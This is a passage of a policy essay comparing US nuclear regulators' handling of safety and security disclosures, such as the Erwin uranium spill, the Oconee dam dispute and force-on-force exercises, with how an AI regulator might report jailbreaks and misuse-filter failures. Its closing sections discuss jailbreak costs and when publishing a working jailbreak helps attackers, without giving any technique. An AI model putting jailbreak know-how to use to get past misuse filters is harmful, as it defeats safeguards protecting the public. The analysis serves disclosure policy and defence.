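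Some events fall under both sets of rules, for example when someone tampers with a reactor's controls. The NRC's *Physical Security Event Notifications, Reports, and Records* (2024), a guide for licensees, allows a company to meet both reporting duties with one written report. The NRC then has to separate the safety information from the security information paragraph by paragraph. An AI regulator would have to do this far more often, because a misuse filter that breaks by accident is also a security weakness.

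The exemption for failures with a timely substitute would matter for AI too. If the developer in the earlier example had switched to a back-up filter within minutes of its outage, a rule copied from section 73.1210 would let it record the outage in its own files without reporting it. That seems reasonable for one short outage, but the regulator would not learn of a tenth unless it read the log.

### What has changed in 2026

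The NRC did not change either safety rule in the first half of 2026. It last amended section 50.73 in 2007 and section 50.72 in 2023. In March 2026 it added Part 53, a set of rules mainly for advanced reactors, and updated the security reporting rules to cover them. Part 53, as published in the eCFR, requires the same eight-hour notice for a degraded barrier and applies the same test for the written report.

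Security reporting may change more. In June, the NRC proposed dropping the written report that follows an eight-hour notification, the kind that covers the broken camera. It considers these events to be of low security significance and would follow up at its next routine inspection. It would also drop the written report after a 15-minute notification, reasoning that its staff would go to the site promptly after an attack and document what they found.

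Companies must currently keep each log entry for three years or until the licence ends, whichever is later. The proposal would also change "later" to "earlier", so after three years companies could discard the only record of a camera failure that a guard covered in time.

The NRC has a point about the 15-minute cases, because people would learn of an armed attack on a plant without a written report. Its reasoning is weaker for the eight-hour cases, because a company must state in the written report the root cause and whether the failure is recurring, and a later inspection may not cover either in the same detail. Secret reports are also easier to abolish than public ones, because residents and journalists can't read them and so wouldn't notice a difference.

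The proposal was probably still pending in late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under the same executive order. A broader overhaul of reactor licensing was due to follow. Its final version was due in December, according to *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (American Nuclear Society, 2026). The overhaul revises Part 50, which contains both safety reporting rules, so the safety deadlines could still change.

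### How security results left the public pages

Besides using companies' reports, the NRC inspects and grades power plants under a programme called the Reactor Oversight Process, which covers seven areas of performance, including security. Each inspection finding gets a colour. Green means very low significance, White low to moderate, Yellow substantial and Red high.

The NRC used to publish the colours of security findings. In comments to the NRC, the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS, 2008), a science advocacy group, reproduced 2002 pages from the agency's website that showed a Yellow security finding at the Vermont Yankee plant. The entry gave the general subject, "response strategy weaknesses", and recorded that an NRC specialist had confirmed the temporary protections, but it didn't describe the weaknesses. According to UCS, the NRC considered whether such entries would help an attacker,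 first when it designed the programme and again after the attacks of September 2001, and both times judged them safe to publish.

The commissioners who head the NRC later decided to withhold security assessments from the public. According to the NRC's *Basis Document for Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), part of the agency's inspection manual, the Commission asked staff for options in November 2003. It chose to keep security in the oversight programme but assess it separately, and it directed staff to "make no information publicly available". In August 2004 the staff removed the security assessments from the public pages and restricted even inspection documents that contained no Safeguards Information (SGI). The NRC was already withholding security inspection reports and their cover letters in response to the 2001 attacks.

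The Commission later restored some public access after staff offered new options. It chose to disclose that a security inspection had taken place and that inspectors had found problems, along with limited information about those problems. According to the NRC's *Inspection Reports for Operating Power Reactors*, the public can now read the cover letter of a security inspection report but not the details of the findings. The NRC was releasing these letters by 2008 at the latest, because it mentioned them in a question that UCS answered that September.

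In July 2011 the Commission agreed to resume counting security findings in each plant's overall assessment. Under the manual's July 2026 edition, the NRC still withholds the nature of any security finding and the number of *greater-than-Green* findings (White, Yellow or Red).

### What the NRC shows for each plant

The 2011 decision put security back into the *action matrix*, which sets how closely the NRC supervises each plant and has a public summary. More serious findings can bring extra inspections and, in the worst case, an order to shut down. For safety findings, a reader can look up the exact colour and an account of the problem. The summary shows only whether security findings are Green or greater-than-Green, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. Readers therefore can't tell a White finding, which the NRC regards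 as a low-to-moderate problem, from a Red one, which it regards as grave. The plant's position in the matrix may hint at how serious a finding is, since it depends on the number and seriousness of the findings.

The inspection manual lists the number of greater-than-Green findings among the details that the NRC withholds, yet the annual report to Congress gives a national total. The two are consistent if the NRC withholds only the count for a particular plant or inspection. The manual doesn't state this, but it discusses the number alongside other details of individual inspections, and a national total doesn't identify any one plant.

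The total can still reveal the withheld number of findings at each plant. If the annual report shows two greater-than-Green findings and the action matrix flags two plants over the same period, each plant must have had one. If the report shows three, a reader can work out that one plant had two and the other had one, but not which was which. In 2025 the total was zero, so every plant had none.

### The 2025 totals

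The annual report is the NRC's version of aggregate reporting. It gives these results for 2025:

| | Power plants | Fuel facilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security inspections** | 156 | 6 | 162 |
| **Green findings** | 57 | Not used | 57 |
| **Greater-than-Green findings** | 0 | Not used | 0 |
| **Severity Level IV violations** | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **More serious violations** | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **All findings** | 61 | 3 | 64 |

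The severity levels form a second scale, from I (most serious) to IV. The NRC uses it for all violations at fuel facilities. At power plants, it uses the scale for violations that the colour ratings don't adequately cover, such as deliberate ones or those that obstructed its oversight. A year without a greater-than-Green finding can therefore still include serious misconduct. The public report doesn't describe the two more serious violations or specify whether they were Level III, II or I.

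The totals are most useful for showing which types of weakness are common, without revealing which plants are exposed. Cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 findings at power plants, far more than any other area, and the NRC expects the number to fall as companies' programmes mature. An AI regulator could publish the same kind of breakdown, with separate counts for filter failures, jailbreaks and gaps in the protection of model weights.

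Totals are a much less reliable measure of whether security is improving. The NRC recorded 48% fewer findings than in 2024, while the number of inspections fell only from 180 to 162. It attributes the drop to large reductions in findings on cybersecurity, access control and equipment, but also to its own move towards more selective inspections. In June 2025 it told inspectors to examine only the minimum number of items that its procedures require. The published numbers don't show whether findings fell because plants became more secure or because inspectors looked at less.

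Grouping also hides less when the group is small. The three violations at fuel facilities all concerned access control. BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, are the only two US facilities in this class, so a reader has an even chance of guessing where any one violation occurred. The same would happen with AI, because only a handful of companies make the most capable models. If a regulator announced one serious failure to protect model weights without naming the company, journalists could quickly narrow it down to a few companies, and those that had done nothing wrong would also come under suspicion.

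### Mock attacks

The NRC also tests each site every three years with *force-on-force exercises*. NRC inspectors study the site's defences and design attack scenarios with help from US special operations troops. A mock attacking force then tries to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool, while the plant's guards try to stop it using simulated weapons.

In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises at 17 power plants and one fuel facility. It cancelled three more, two because of bad weather and one because of the government shutdown. It rated 30 exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In a marginal exercise, the attackers simulate destroying some equipment, but the guards save enough to prevent the worst outcome. In an ineffective one, the company fails to show that it can carry out its defence plan as the NRC requires.

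Both ineffective exercises led only to Green findings, as did all eight from 2018 to 2025. A plant can therefore fail a mock attack and still have only Green findings in the public record. The NRC may have good reasons for this. For example, the guards may have failed for a narrow reason that the plant corrected the same day. But readers could wrongly take Green to mean that the defences worked, and nothing on the plant's public page would correct them.

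### The closed half of the annual report

The details of each finding and exercise are in a second volume, Enclosure 2, which the NRC sends to Congress but doesn't publish. The NRC (2026) sent the cover letter to the chairs of two committees and three subcommittees on 16 June, with copies to their Democratic counterparts. It asked them to limit access to people with a need to know.

Enclosure 2 contains no classified information. The NRC withholds it as security-related information under section 2.390, so it hasn't had to meet the SGI standard of showing that disclosing the outcome of a particular exercise would make an attack significantly more likely.

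The letter also says that the NRC makes sure the plant has *compensatory measures* in place, such as extra armed guards or additional barriers, until the company corrects the problem. The agency says these provide "an equivalent level of protection". For the broken camera, that could mean posting an officer at the north fence until a technician replaces it.

### The 2008 criticisms

UCS accepted that the 2001 attacks justified withholding more than before, but complained that the NRC had gone much further than it needed to. Its best argument concerned compensatory measures. If a plant must immediately correct a defect or compensate for it, no known weakness should ever be left unprotected. Refusing to publish a compensated defect then suggests that the NRC doesn't trust the compensatory measure, and that the public's only real protection is the attackers' ignorance.

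That argument is convincing against hiding a finding's colour or general subject, but less convincing against hiding the details. An attacker who knows that an officer is standing in for a camera knows to distract the officer, and the same fault may exist unnoticed at another plant. However, UCS's case didn't depend on publishing the details, because the Vermont Yankee entry it cited as a model had left them out.

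The argument also depends on having a good substitute, which an AI developer may lack. A developer that learns of a universal jailbreak can set its filter to block more requests for a while, but this may not stop the jailbreak. It can also withdraw the model, but this is expensive, as Anthropic found with Fable 5.

UCS also argued that secrecy weakened enforcement. Investors read the NRC's safety grades and have marked companies down for bad ones, so managers try hard to avoid them. The NRC shielded poor performers from that pressure by hiding security grades. UCS gave no figures for the effect, but the mechanism is plausible. The 2011 decision restored some of the pressure because investors can now see when a security finding is greater than Green. A failed mock attack that ends in a Green finding still doesn't hurt a company's reputation.

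The most concrete evidence in the comments is that plant owners disclosed different amounts in response to the same questions. In December 2007 the NRC publicly asked them five questions about whether their guards stayed alert on duty. Exelon made its answers completely public. Callaway and South Texas Project released some of theirs, Vermont Yankee and Indian Point released only a covering letter, and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) released nothing. UCS concluded that either Exelon had revealed sensitive information or TVA had withheld harmless information. Both companies could have been right about their main text, since their answers may have differed in detail. But it is hard to see how a covering letter could help an attacker, and the range of responses suggests that how much the public learned depended largely on the company.

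UCS complained that the Commission had never publicly explained why it reversed the staff's judgement in 2004. UCS suspected, without direct evidence, that the commissioners feared bad publicity. Full-scale mock attacks were about to resume that November, and before 2001 a high percentage of them had ended with the attackers destroying enough equipment to cause a meltdown. The NRC's stated reason is that it doesn't want to inform possible adversaries about a plant's vulnerabilities, which is a legitimate aim. But the papers behind the 2004 decision are not public, so outsiders can't check whether the commissioners had new evidence of danger.

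UCS proposed that the NRC put security grades back on the public pages, publish its procedure for choosing a finding's colour, and print yearly totals alongside the three-year ones in its annual report. The procedure would help readers understand how a plant can fail a mock attack and receive a Green. Yearly totals matter because ten findings over three years could be six, then three, then one, or the reverse, and only the rising pattern is a warning. The NRC now prints yearly figures.

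UCS also suggested a temporary panel with members from a public interest group, a state government, the press, congressional staff and the nuclear industry. They would obtain clearance, compare the public and non-public versions of the annual report, and state whether the NRC had withheld the right information. Of all the proposals, this one addresses the problem of trust most directly, because it would give the public an independent opinion on the secret material without releasing it.

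### What a resident can learn

Suppose a woman lives five miles from one of the 17 power plants that had a mock attack in 2025. If a safety barrier at the plant corrodes, she can read about it in a notice and later in a full report that names the maker of the failed part. She can compare the company's explanation with the one it gave after the last such event, and take both documents to a public meeting.

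On security, she can find out that inspectors visited, that they found something, and whether the NRC rated it Green or worse, but not whether the guards stopped the mock attackers. The annual report does let her roughly estimate the chance that her plant failed. The NRC gives colours only to power plants, so the two Green findings mean both failures were at power plants, and at most two of the 17 failed. Without other information, the chance that hers did is no more than about 12%. If it did fail, she can't learn how badly the exercise went, whether it was the plant's first failure or how long the repair took.

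She also can't find out about a camera failure that a guard covered in time, because the company may never have reported it to the NRC. If the plant gets a greater-than-Green finding, she will know that something was wrong but not how serious it was.

The NRC's best argument for withholding the results of mock attacks from the public is that attackers can choose their target. A list of plants that recently failed would show them where to look first, and a plant with one correctable fault may have weak management that produces others. This is a good reason to withhold a result while the plant is fixing the problem. The argument is much weaker a year or two after the repair, when the guards have retrained and a new exercise may have replaced the old result. But no date or event triggers publication, so the public cannot learn the outcome of either a 2018 exercise or one from last year.

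For now she has to trust the NRC's judgement, and the agency plans to do less of the testing itself. It is cutting its routine security inspection procedures from 11 to 4, though it says these will still cover every key area. After 2028 it intends to stop running its own mock attacks and instead observe one exercise run by each company.

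## When nuclear secrecy hid safety problems

The NRC publishes safety reports and withholds security reports, which works only if someone sorts them correctly. In 2006, a spill at a uranium plant in Erwin, Tennessee, could have killed a worker, and the NRC kept it from the public for 13 months under a security policy. The NRC also doubted for years that the reactors at the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina could withstand the failure of an upstream dam, and it marked many of its papers on the subject as security-related. It reversed its policy on Erwin within months of the spill becoming public. It still withholds parts of the Oconee record, and the case for secrecy there is harder to dismiss.

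### The spill at Erwin

Nuclear Fuel Services makes fuel for the US Navy's reactors and dilutes weapons-grade uranium for commercial power plants. The spill happened on the commercial side. Both kinds of work involve highly enriched uranium, which can start a chain reaction by accident if enough of it collects in a compact shape. Engineers call this *criticality*. Dissolved uranium is safe in a narrow pipe because many of the neutrons that would keep the reaction going escape through the walls, but in a wide tank or a pit more of them hit other uranium atoms. A criticality accident gives off a burst of radiation that can kill people nearby, though it doesn't explode like a bomb.

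According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2006* (2007), workers had drained some filters to move an unused glovebox, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves, and failed to reseal the system tightly. When the plant next sent uranium solution through the line, on 6 March 2006, about 35 litres leaked into the glovebox and ran out through its drains onto the floor. Workers had reported a yellowish liquid in the glovebox several times before, but their supervisors assumed it was natural uranium left over from testing and didn't fully investigate. CBS News' *Tenn. Nuke Accident Hidden From Public*, an Associated Press story, says the leak was discovered when a supervisor saw yellow liquid running under a door into a hallway.

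A chain reaction could have started in the glovebox, which had the wrong shape and no controls to stop liquid from building up, or in an old elevator pit in the floor. None did, but the NRC thought that if one had, at least one worker would likely have received enough radiation to cause acute illness or death.

It is harder to tell how close the plant came to criticality. Representative Joe Barton (2007), the senior Republican on the House energy committee, wrote that the volume involved was "more than enough for criticality to be possible". But the NRC had used those words about the whole transfer, of which the 35 litres were only a part, and had added "in different circumstances". The spill was still serious. *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* (Wald, 2007) reported that it kept the plant closed for seven months. The company filled the elevator pit with concrete, and the NRC carried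 out three reviews before letting that part of the plant restart.

### The policy that hid the spill

The NRC normally posts event reports online, but it withheld the one on the spill under a policy from August 2004. That month, it also took security assessments of power plants off its public pages.

Earlier that year Naval Reactors, the Energy Department office responsible for the Navy's reactors, had sent the NRC a classified request. The office was worried about documents on the NRC's website concerning Nuclear Fuel Services and BWX Technologies, the two companies that process highly enriched uranium for it. Barton said the concern was that the documents could weaken security if someone gathered them together. This is the *mosaic problem*, the risk that individually harmless pieces of information reveal a secret when combined.

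NRC staff responded by marking all future correspondence with the two companies about Naval Reactors work "Official Use Only", a label for unclassified information that an agency doesn't want to release. They also removed 1,740 documents from the public archive. The label then spread to the commercial side of the Erwin plant. In a letter to Congress, NRC chairman Dale Klein (2007) explained that the commercial process also starts with highly enriched uranium, so information about it could raise similar concerns.

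Some officials knew about the spill. The NRC sent its inspection report to Tennessee's radiological health division in June 2006, and its inspector at the plant spoke to the mayor of Erwin in the weeks after the event. Residents had no access to this information, and the policy also kept them from using their right to request a hearing. In February 2007 the NRC changed the terms of the plant's licence and gave anyone affected 20 days to request one. Wald found that the document containing this notice was stamped "official use only", so the public could not read it, and nobody requested a hearing.

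Klein admitted that the NRC had not explicitly considered hearing rights when it adopted the policy. The policy was secret too, in part because it mentioned the classified request, so residents didn't know it existed and couldn't object to it.

### How the spill came out

The spill became public because the NRC must report the most significant safety events to Congress every year. According to the Associated Press, the commissioners held a special vote so that the report could name the plant. The table of contents in one version of the report still lists the event only as a spill at a "Fuel Fabrication Facility".

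The report appeared in April 2007, and the Associated Press revealed the secrecy policy in May. At a closed meeting that month, Commissioner Edward McGaffigan said that keeping security information from terrorists was "entirely separate" from dealing with an event that could have killed a worker. Luis Reyes, the NRC's executive director for operations and one of the officials involved in the 2004 policy, agreed that "the pendulum maybe swung too far".

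Senior members of both parties wrote to the NRC on 3 July. On 19 July the agency released the February order, a redacted transcript of the closed meeting and a review of the company's performance (NRC, 2007), and gave the public a new chance to request a hearing. At the end of August the Commission dropped the blanket policy and put the two companies under the same disclosure rules as other licensees. The policy had affected about 1,900 documents and 45 licence amendments, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Dingell, Stupak Applaud NRC for Eliminating Blanket Secrecy Policy* (2007).

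The following May, the NRC (2008) posted 58 event reports from the two plants, including one on the spill and one on the elevator pit. The sensitive information it removed was mainly building identifiers.

Those redactions are the best evidence that the NRC could have published the report in 2006. Klein had defended the secrecy by saying that the documents described how the plant handled highly enriched uranium inside its high-security area. Those details could be useful to a thief, as could the name of a building. But residents needed to know that workers failed to reseal a filter and that supervisors explained away a yellow liquid, and neither fact would help a thief. The NRC used redactions to separate the two kinds of information 26 months after the spill.

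The company doesn't seem to have gained much from the silence either. Timothy Lindstrom, an executive who joined after the spill, told the Associated Press that it would "clearly" have been better to have the discussion 18 months earlier.

### What the NRC knew about Oconee

Oconee's three reactors stand 11 miles downstream of the Jocassee Dam. Duke Energy owns both the plant and the dam. If the dam failed, the flood could disable the equipment that cools the reactors, much as a tsunami did at Fukushima in 2011.

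According to Criscione (2012), in *Inadequately Sized Flood Wall at Oconee Nuclear Station*, the NRC had known of the danger since 2006. In August 2008 it formally asked Duke for information about external flooding. The NRC's internal paper *Oconee Flood Protection and the Jocassee Dam Hazard* stated that the plant did "not appear to have adequate protection" and set out a basis for letting it keep running through December 2010. A staff member later filed a dissent under the NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process*, refusing to endorse a letter to Duke. The letter accepted that Duke's analysis covered the worst flood a dam failure could cause, but the staff member thought the analysis had assumed the wrong reservoir levels.

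The internal paper and the dissent are about engineering and water levels, but both carried the marking for security-related information, the tier below Safeguards Information. When someone requested the correspondence with Duke under the Freedom of Information Act, the NRC released only a four-page interim reply in full and withheld parts of at least five other documents from 2008 and 2009.

### What Perkins and Criscione alleged

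In 2010 the NRC put Richard Perkins, one of its risk engineers, in charge of a review of dam failures and flooding at US nuclear plants. He told HuffPost that the review was always supposed to be public, and that managers pushed almost immediately to exclude certain information. The agency faced the question of secrecy by May 2011. *Handling of Information Concerning Flooding of Nuclear Power Plants* (Correia, 2011), a draft memo from the head of risk analysis to the head of security operations, lists Perkins as the contact.

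In 2012 Perkins complained to the NRC's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog. In his letter, he accused officials of falsely citing security to justify redacting large portions of the review, according to HuffPost's *Flood Threat To Nuclear Plants Covered Up By Regulators, NRC Whistleblower Claims*.

Lawrence Criscione, another NRC engineer, supported him in an email to the agency's chairman and several congressional offices that September. He wrote that the withheld documents he had read dealt only with natural events and flaws in the dam's design or construction, not with terrorism, sabotage or intruders. He put the chance of core damage at Oconee at around 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the figure for similar US plants. He also complained that the deadline for adequate flood protection had slipped from November 2011 to 2016. Criscione acknowledged that he had not worked on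 the issue, had made only a cursory review of the documents, and had probably missed some.

The Inspector General does not appear to have published a finding that settles Perkins's charge. A later inquiry did have a public result, but it concerned floods rather than secrecy. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2017), which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, asked the NRC to investigate Criscione's claim that the agency had failed to protect Oconee and 18 other plants. The NRC investigated its own conduct and concluded that it had acted appropriately and that the risks from dam failures were very small. The Office called those findings reasonable but said that Criscione and the experts who agreed with him had raised serious concerns.

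By then Duke had finished its flood improvements. Cathy Haney, an NRC regional administrator, told WGOG that the plant was adequately protected even if the dam failed (*Flood protection improvements at Oconee Nuclear*). She said the years of delay were needed to get the analysis right and to take in the lessons of Fukushima. Haney may be correct, but this doesn't help justify the markings, because if the risk was always small, the public could have been told so.

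### Is a weak dam also a target?

The argument for secrecy is that a dam whose failure could cause three reactors to melt down is an attractive target. In its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2017), the NRC withheld a diagram of the dam under an exemption for information whose release could endanger someone's life or safety.

Criscione replied that safety and security need different remedies. A flood wall addresses the safety problem. If the dam is also a target, the government should guard it, and should have done so within months of learning of the danger in 2006. The Union of Concerned Scientists had made much the same argument in 2008 about compensatory measures at power plants.

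He was right that secrecy is a poor substitute for protection, but the fact that the documents never mention terrorism proves less than he thought. Water from a broken dam reaches the same height whether an earthquake or a bomb broke the dam. An attacker can therefore learn from a safety study how much damage a successful attack would do, even if the study's author never considered one.

The main facts in the dispute would have been useful to different people:

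| Fact | Use to an attacker | Use to a resident |
|---|---|---|
| **Oconee is 11 miles below the dam** | None, since any map shows it | Little, for the same reason |
| **The NRC doubted the plant's flood protection** | Suggests that the dam is worth attacking | Shows that the regulator is allowing a known weakness |
| **Height of the flood and time to meltdown** | Helps predict whether an attack would succeed | Helps in judging the flood wall and planning an escape |
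| **Deadline moved from 2011 to 2016** | Shows how long the weakness will last | Shows that the repair is late |
| **Cross-section of the dam** | Could help in planning a breach | Very little |

Only the cross-section can be sorted as clearly as the facts at Erwin. The rows on the flood and the deadline would have helped both groups, and sometimes a single sentence has both uses. Criscione wrote that a dam failure would cause all three reactors to melt down within a certain time. The public copy of his email leaves the time blank, so people who live near the plant can read the warning but can't tell how long they would have to leave.

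The NRC should have published its doubts and the deadline. This would have helped an attacker little, because anyone able to destroy a large dam could already see on a map that a nuclear plant was downstream. Residents had no other way to learn that their regulator considered the plant poorly protected. Whether the NRC should also have published the height of the flood is less clear. The height would have helped an attacker more than the deadline would, but without it no outsider could check whether the wall was high enough, which the NRC's own staff disagreed about.

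The agency did eventually redact one document sensibly, withholding only the cross-section from the public version of a study estimating how likely the dam was to fail.

### The return of secrecy at Oconee

Much of the Oconee record became public after a lawsuit by Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that supports government whistleblowers. In 2013 the NRC gave PEER documents including a letter from Criscione to the NRC chairman. According to PEER, the agencies responsible for dams, including the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), had already agreed to the release.

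Some of that openness ended in 2018, when the NRC and FERC signed an agreement on *critical energy/electric infrastructure information*, a separate legal category for details about the power system. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2018), the agreement lets the NRC consult FERC to have information in NRC files put in this category, which exempts it from freedom-of-information requests. The agencies have kept renewing the agreement, most recently in their *Fourth Addendum to Memorandum of Understanding*.

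They used it when Duke applied to run Oconee for another 20 years. Two environmental groups, Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club, argued that the NRC had not properly considered a dam failure. In August 2024 FERC approved redactions to a set of 12 documents from the case. On the NRC's *CEII Designation Form*, officials ticked "yes" when asked whether the information could be useful in planning an attack, and wrote that it should stay protected "as long as the project is in operation." The designation lapses after five years, but the form includes a recommendation to renew it.

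The redactions extended to older documents. The NRC reissued a 2022 ruling by its licensing judges with numbers removed, then removed the units of measurement as well, for consistency with other documents. It is difficult to see how the units alone could help an attacker. According to Beyond Nuclear's *Extending reactor licenses under a 385 foot dam?*, the NRC also withdrew a 2011 safety evaluation it had previously released to Greenpeace. Withdrawing a document does little to stop an attacker who can find an old copy, but it makes it harder for a resident to quote the official version at a hearing.

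The NRC renewed Oconee's licences in 2025 while the groups' appeal was pending. In June 2026 the Commission rejected the appeal. It also ruled that nobody may challenge FERC's redactions in an NRC proceeding (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*), so the judges in a licence renewal case can't decide whether the public may read the evidence about the plant's main flood risk.

### How a marking spreads

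At both plants, the trouble started with a legitimate worry about a few documents. Officials then applied the marking to a whole category because that was easier to police than individual sentences. At Erwin, the category was a company's work for the Navy, and it grew to include a commercial process that used the same material. At Oconee, it was information about the possible failure of an upstream dam, including staff dissents and repair deadlines. An ordinary mistake in either category became secret without anyone having to decide that it would help an attacker.

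Reversing such a decision takes much longer than making it. Eight months after the Commission abandoned the Erwin policy, the NRC was still redacting documents that it had withheld wholesale.

It also matters who decides what to withhold. The officials who shaped the Erwin policy came from the NRC's operations, legal and finance offices, and they were responding to a request from Naval Reactors. None of them had the job of representing the people of Erwin, which may be why nobody thought about hearing rights. At Oconee, the NRC was withholding papers about its own decision to let the plant run. An NRC transcript shows that NRC staff took part in the 2024 licensing case alongside Duke and the environmental groups. The staff also proposed what to redact.

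PEER accused the NRC of "shielding its negligence". The public record doesn't prove that, and officials can withhold too much without acting in bad faith. They can expect blame if they release something that later helps an attacker, but usually face no consequences for withholding a harmless document. If publication would also embarrass their agency, they have a second reason to withhold, and even an honest official may overestimate the strength of the security argument.

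A small episode from the Oconee case shows a better way to handle possibly sensitive documents. In December 2024 Criscione emailed the licensing judges, who placed the message in the closed file as a precaution and asked NRC staff to check it for sensitive content. The staff found none, and the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2024) made the email public eight days after the judges had withheld it. The precaution did little harm because a particular person had to review a particular document and the judges were waiting for an answer.

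### Which case a jailbreak resembles

A jailbreak report at first resembles the Oconee case, because an official could in good faith mark the whole subject as security-related. The three-hour filter outage in the earlier example is closer to the Erwin case, because it is an operating failure in a sensitive part of the system. A policy that made everything about misuse filters confidential would hide the outage for no good reason.

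However, the sensitive details in a jailbreak report are easier to separate from what the public needs than those in the Oconee papers were. A resident needed the height of the flood to judge whether the wall was high enough, and an attacker could use the same number. Someone judging an AI company doesn't need the inputs that defeat its filter. A jailbreak report is more like the Erwin reports, where an editor could remove the words that gave the sensitive details.

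The difficult part of a jailbreak report is likely to be the cause. If the filter fails to check one kind of input, for example, other developers would learn what to test from a report that named it, but attackers would also learn what to try. A regulator could send that detail to developers in confidence and leave it out of the public version until the flaw is repaired, and the public would lose fairly little.

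Jailbreaks differ from dam weaknesses in two other ways that affect how much secrecy is reasonable. Knowing that a dam is weak is only a small part of what an attacker needs to destroy it, whereas a working jailbreak may be all that someone with an ordinary account needs to get past the filter. There is therefore a stronger case for withholding a jailbreak technique than for withholding the height of a flood. But AI developers can often make repairs much faster. Oconee's flood protection took about ten years from the time the NRC learned of the danger, while Anthropic had a new classifier for Fable 5 in less than three weeks. A developer that asks for years of silence about a jailbreak would need to explain why the repair is taking so long.

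## Does publishing an AI weakness help attackers?

Keeping a jailbreak secret seems obviously safer than publishing it. But the harm from publication depends on how soon the developer fixes the weakness, who wants to use it, and what defenders would do with the information. The full argument for secrecy has four premises:

1. The report tells attackers something they don't know.
2. The weakness stays open long enough for them to use it.
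3. Some of them can use it and will.
4. The added harm outweighs what publication gains in warnings, repairs and learning.

If any of the first three is false, publication does little harm. In the earlier example of the filter outage, the second is false because the filter was working again before anyone wrote the report.

### Theories of when secrecy works

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key quickly, but it can't easily replace a whole cipher system. Programmers often cite a blunter version of the idea, "no security through obscurity", to argue for publishing flaws.

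Kerckhoffs's principle supports less openness than it first appears to. It gives developers a good reason to build filters that hold up even when attackers know how they work, and outsiders a reason to distrust filters that would fail once described. But it doesn't require anyone to publish a jailbreak that still works, because a working jailbreak is more like a copied key than a description of the lock.

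In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) tried to explain why programmers distrust secrecy while soldiers depend on it. He asked how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Publishing the code of a popular program mostly helps defenders, because many programmers can look for faults in it. Publishing a map of a minefield mostly helps attackers, since the army that laid the mines already has the map. Some information helps both sides a great deal, so defenders try to share it only among themselves. A jailbreak technique usually belongs in that group.

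Secrecy also works better against a first attack than against repeated ones. An early draft of the model, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first intruder, but the next one will walk around it. Attackers can probe software thousands of times with almost no effort, so they soon find its hidden defenses. They can also test a chatbot's filter repeatedly by typing a request, reading the refusal and trying again, whereas an intruder who fails to get past a nuclear plant's fence probably won't get a second try.

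Unlike a pit, a hidden camera can go unnoticed by intruders who walk past it. Secrecy should likewise work for longer with a system that quietly flags accounts for review than with a filter that visibly blocks an answer. Shostack, a security writer who admired Swire's paper, objected that it's hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt. This is a weakness in the model because its advice depends on that estimate.

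In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against borrowing their publication rules from software. In 2019, OpenAI had delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse. Critics objected with arguments familiar from computer security, such as that attackers would build their own version anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe answered that openness suits software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically, whereas AI misuse often exploits social habits. For example, criminals had used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software.

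Their paper was about research that makes new kinds of misuse possible, so its conclusion doesn't apply directly to faults in a company's safeguards. A developer can change a filter on its own computers, much as a software company patches a website. But if someone has already used a jailbreak to get help with a pathogen, the remaining defences, such as vaccines and hospitals, are much harder to improve quickly.

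### What attackers already know

How much a report helps attackers depends heavily on the model. Grok 4.5, the weakest of the four that FAR.AI tested, cost only $58 to jailbreak, or $24 for cyberattacks alone, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Some of the building blocks came from public forums and took about 15 minutes to find, so another published jailbreak would save an attacker very little. For the two models that resisted, FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak with its tools would cost more than $14,000. Most attackers would learn something new from a published technique that worked on either of them.

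The best-defended models are also getting harder to break. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that one took 40 times as much expert time to jailbreak for biological misuse as the other. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. Seven hours is only a working day for an expert, so secrecy does more to stop casual attackers than well-funded ones.

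Software records give a rough idea of how often attackers find a flaw before it is published. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, examined 495 flaws that the security firm VulnCheck added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Of these, 23.43% had evidence of attacks on or before the day they were published, down from 28.93% in 2025.

The quarter is a share of only the 495 flaws that somebody attacked, so it doesn't mean that attackers already know about a quarter of all flaws. Defenders probably discovered many of the 495 because of the attacks. Roughly 35,000 flaws were published in those six months, and the early attacks involved about 116 of them, or one in 300. The true proportion is higher because some attacks go unnoticed.

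When attackers do exploit a flaw, they often start before defenders have a patch. Google's security consultancy Mandiant estimates in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that the mean time to exploit a flaw is now minus seven days, which means that attacks begin on average a week before the patch. In 2018 they began on average 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Secrecy comes too late to stop those first attackers, but it may keep others from joining them. At least two groups exploited a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before there was a patch, and three more exploited it afterwards.

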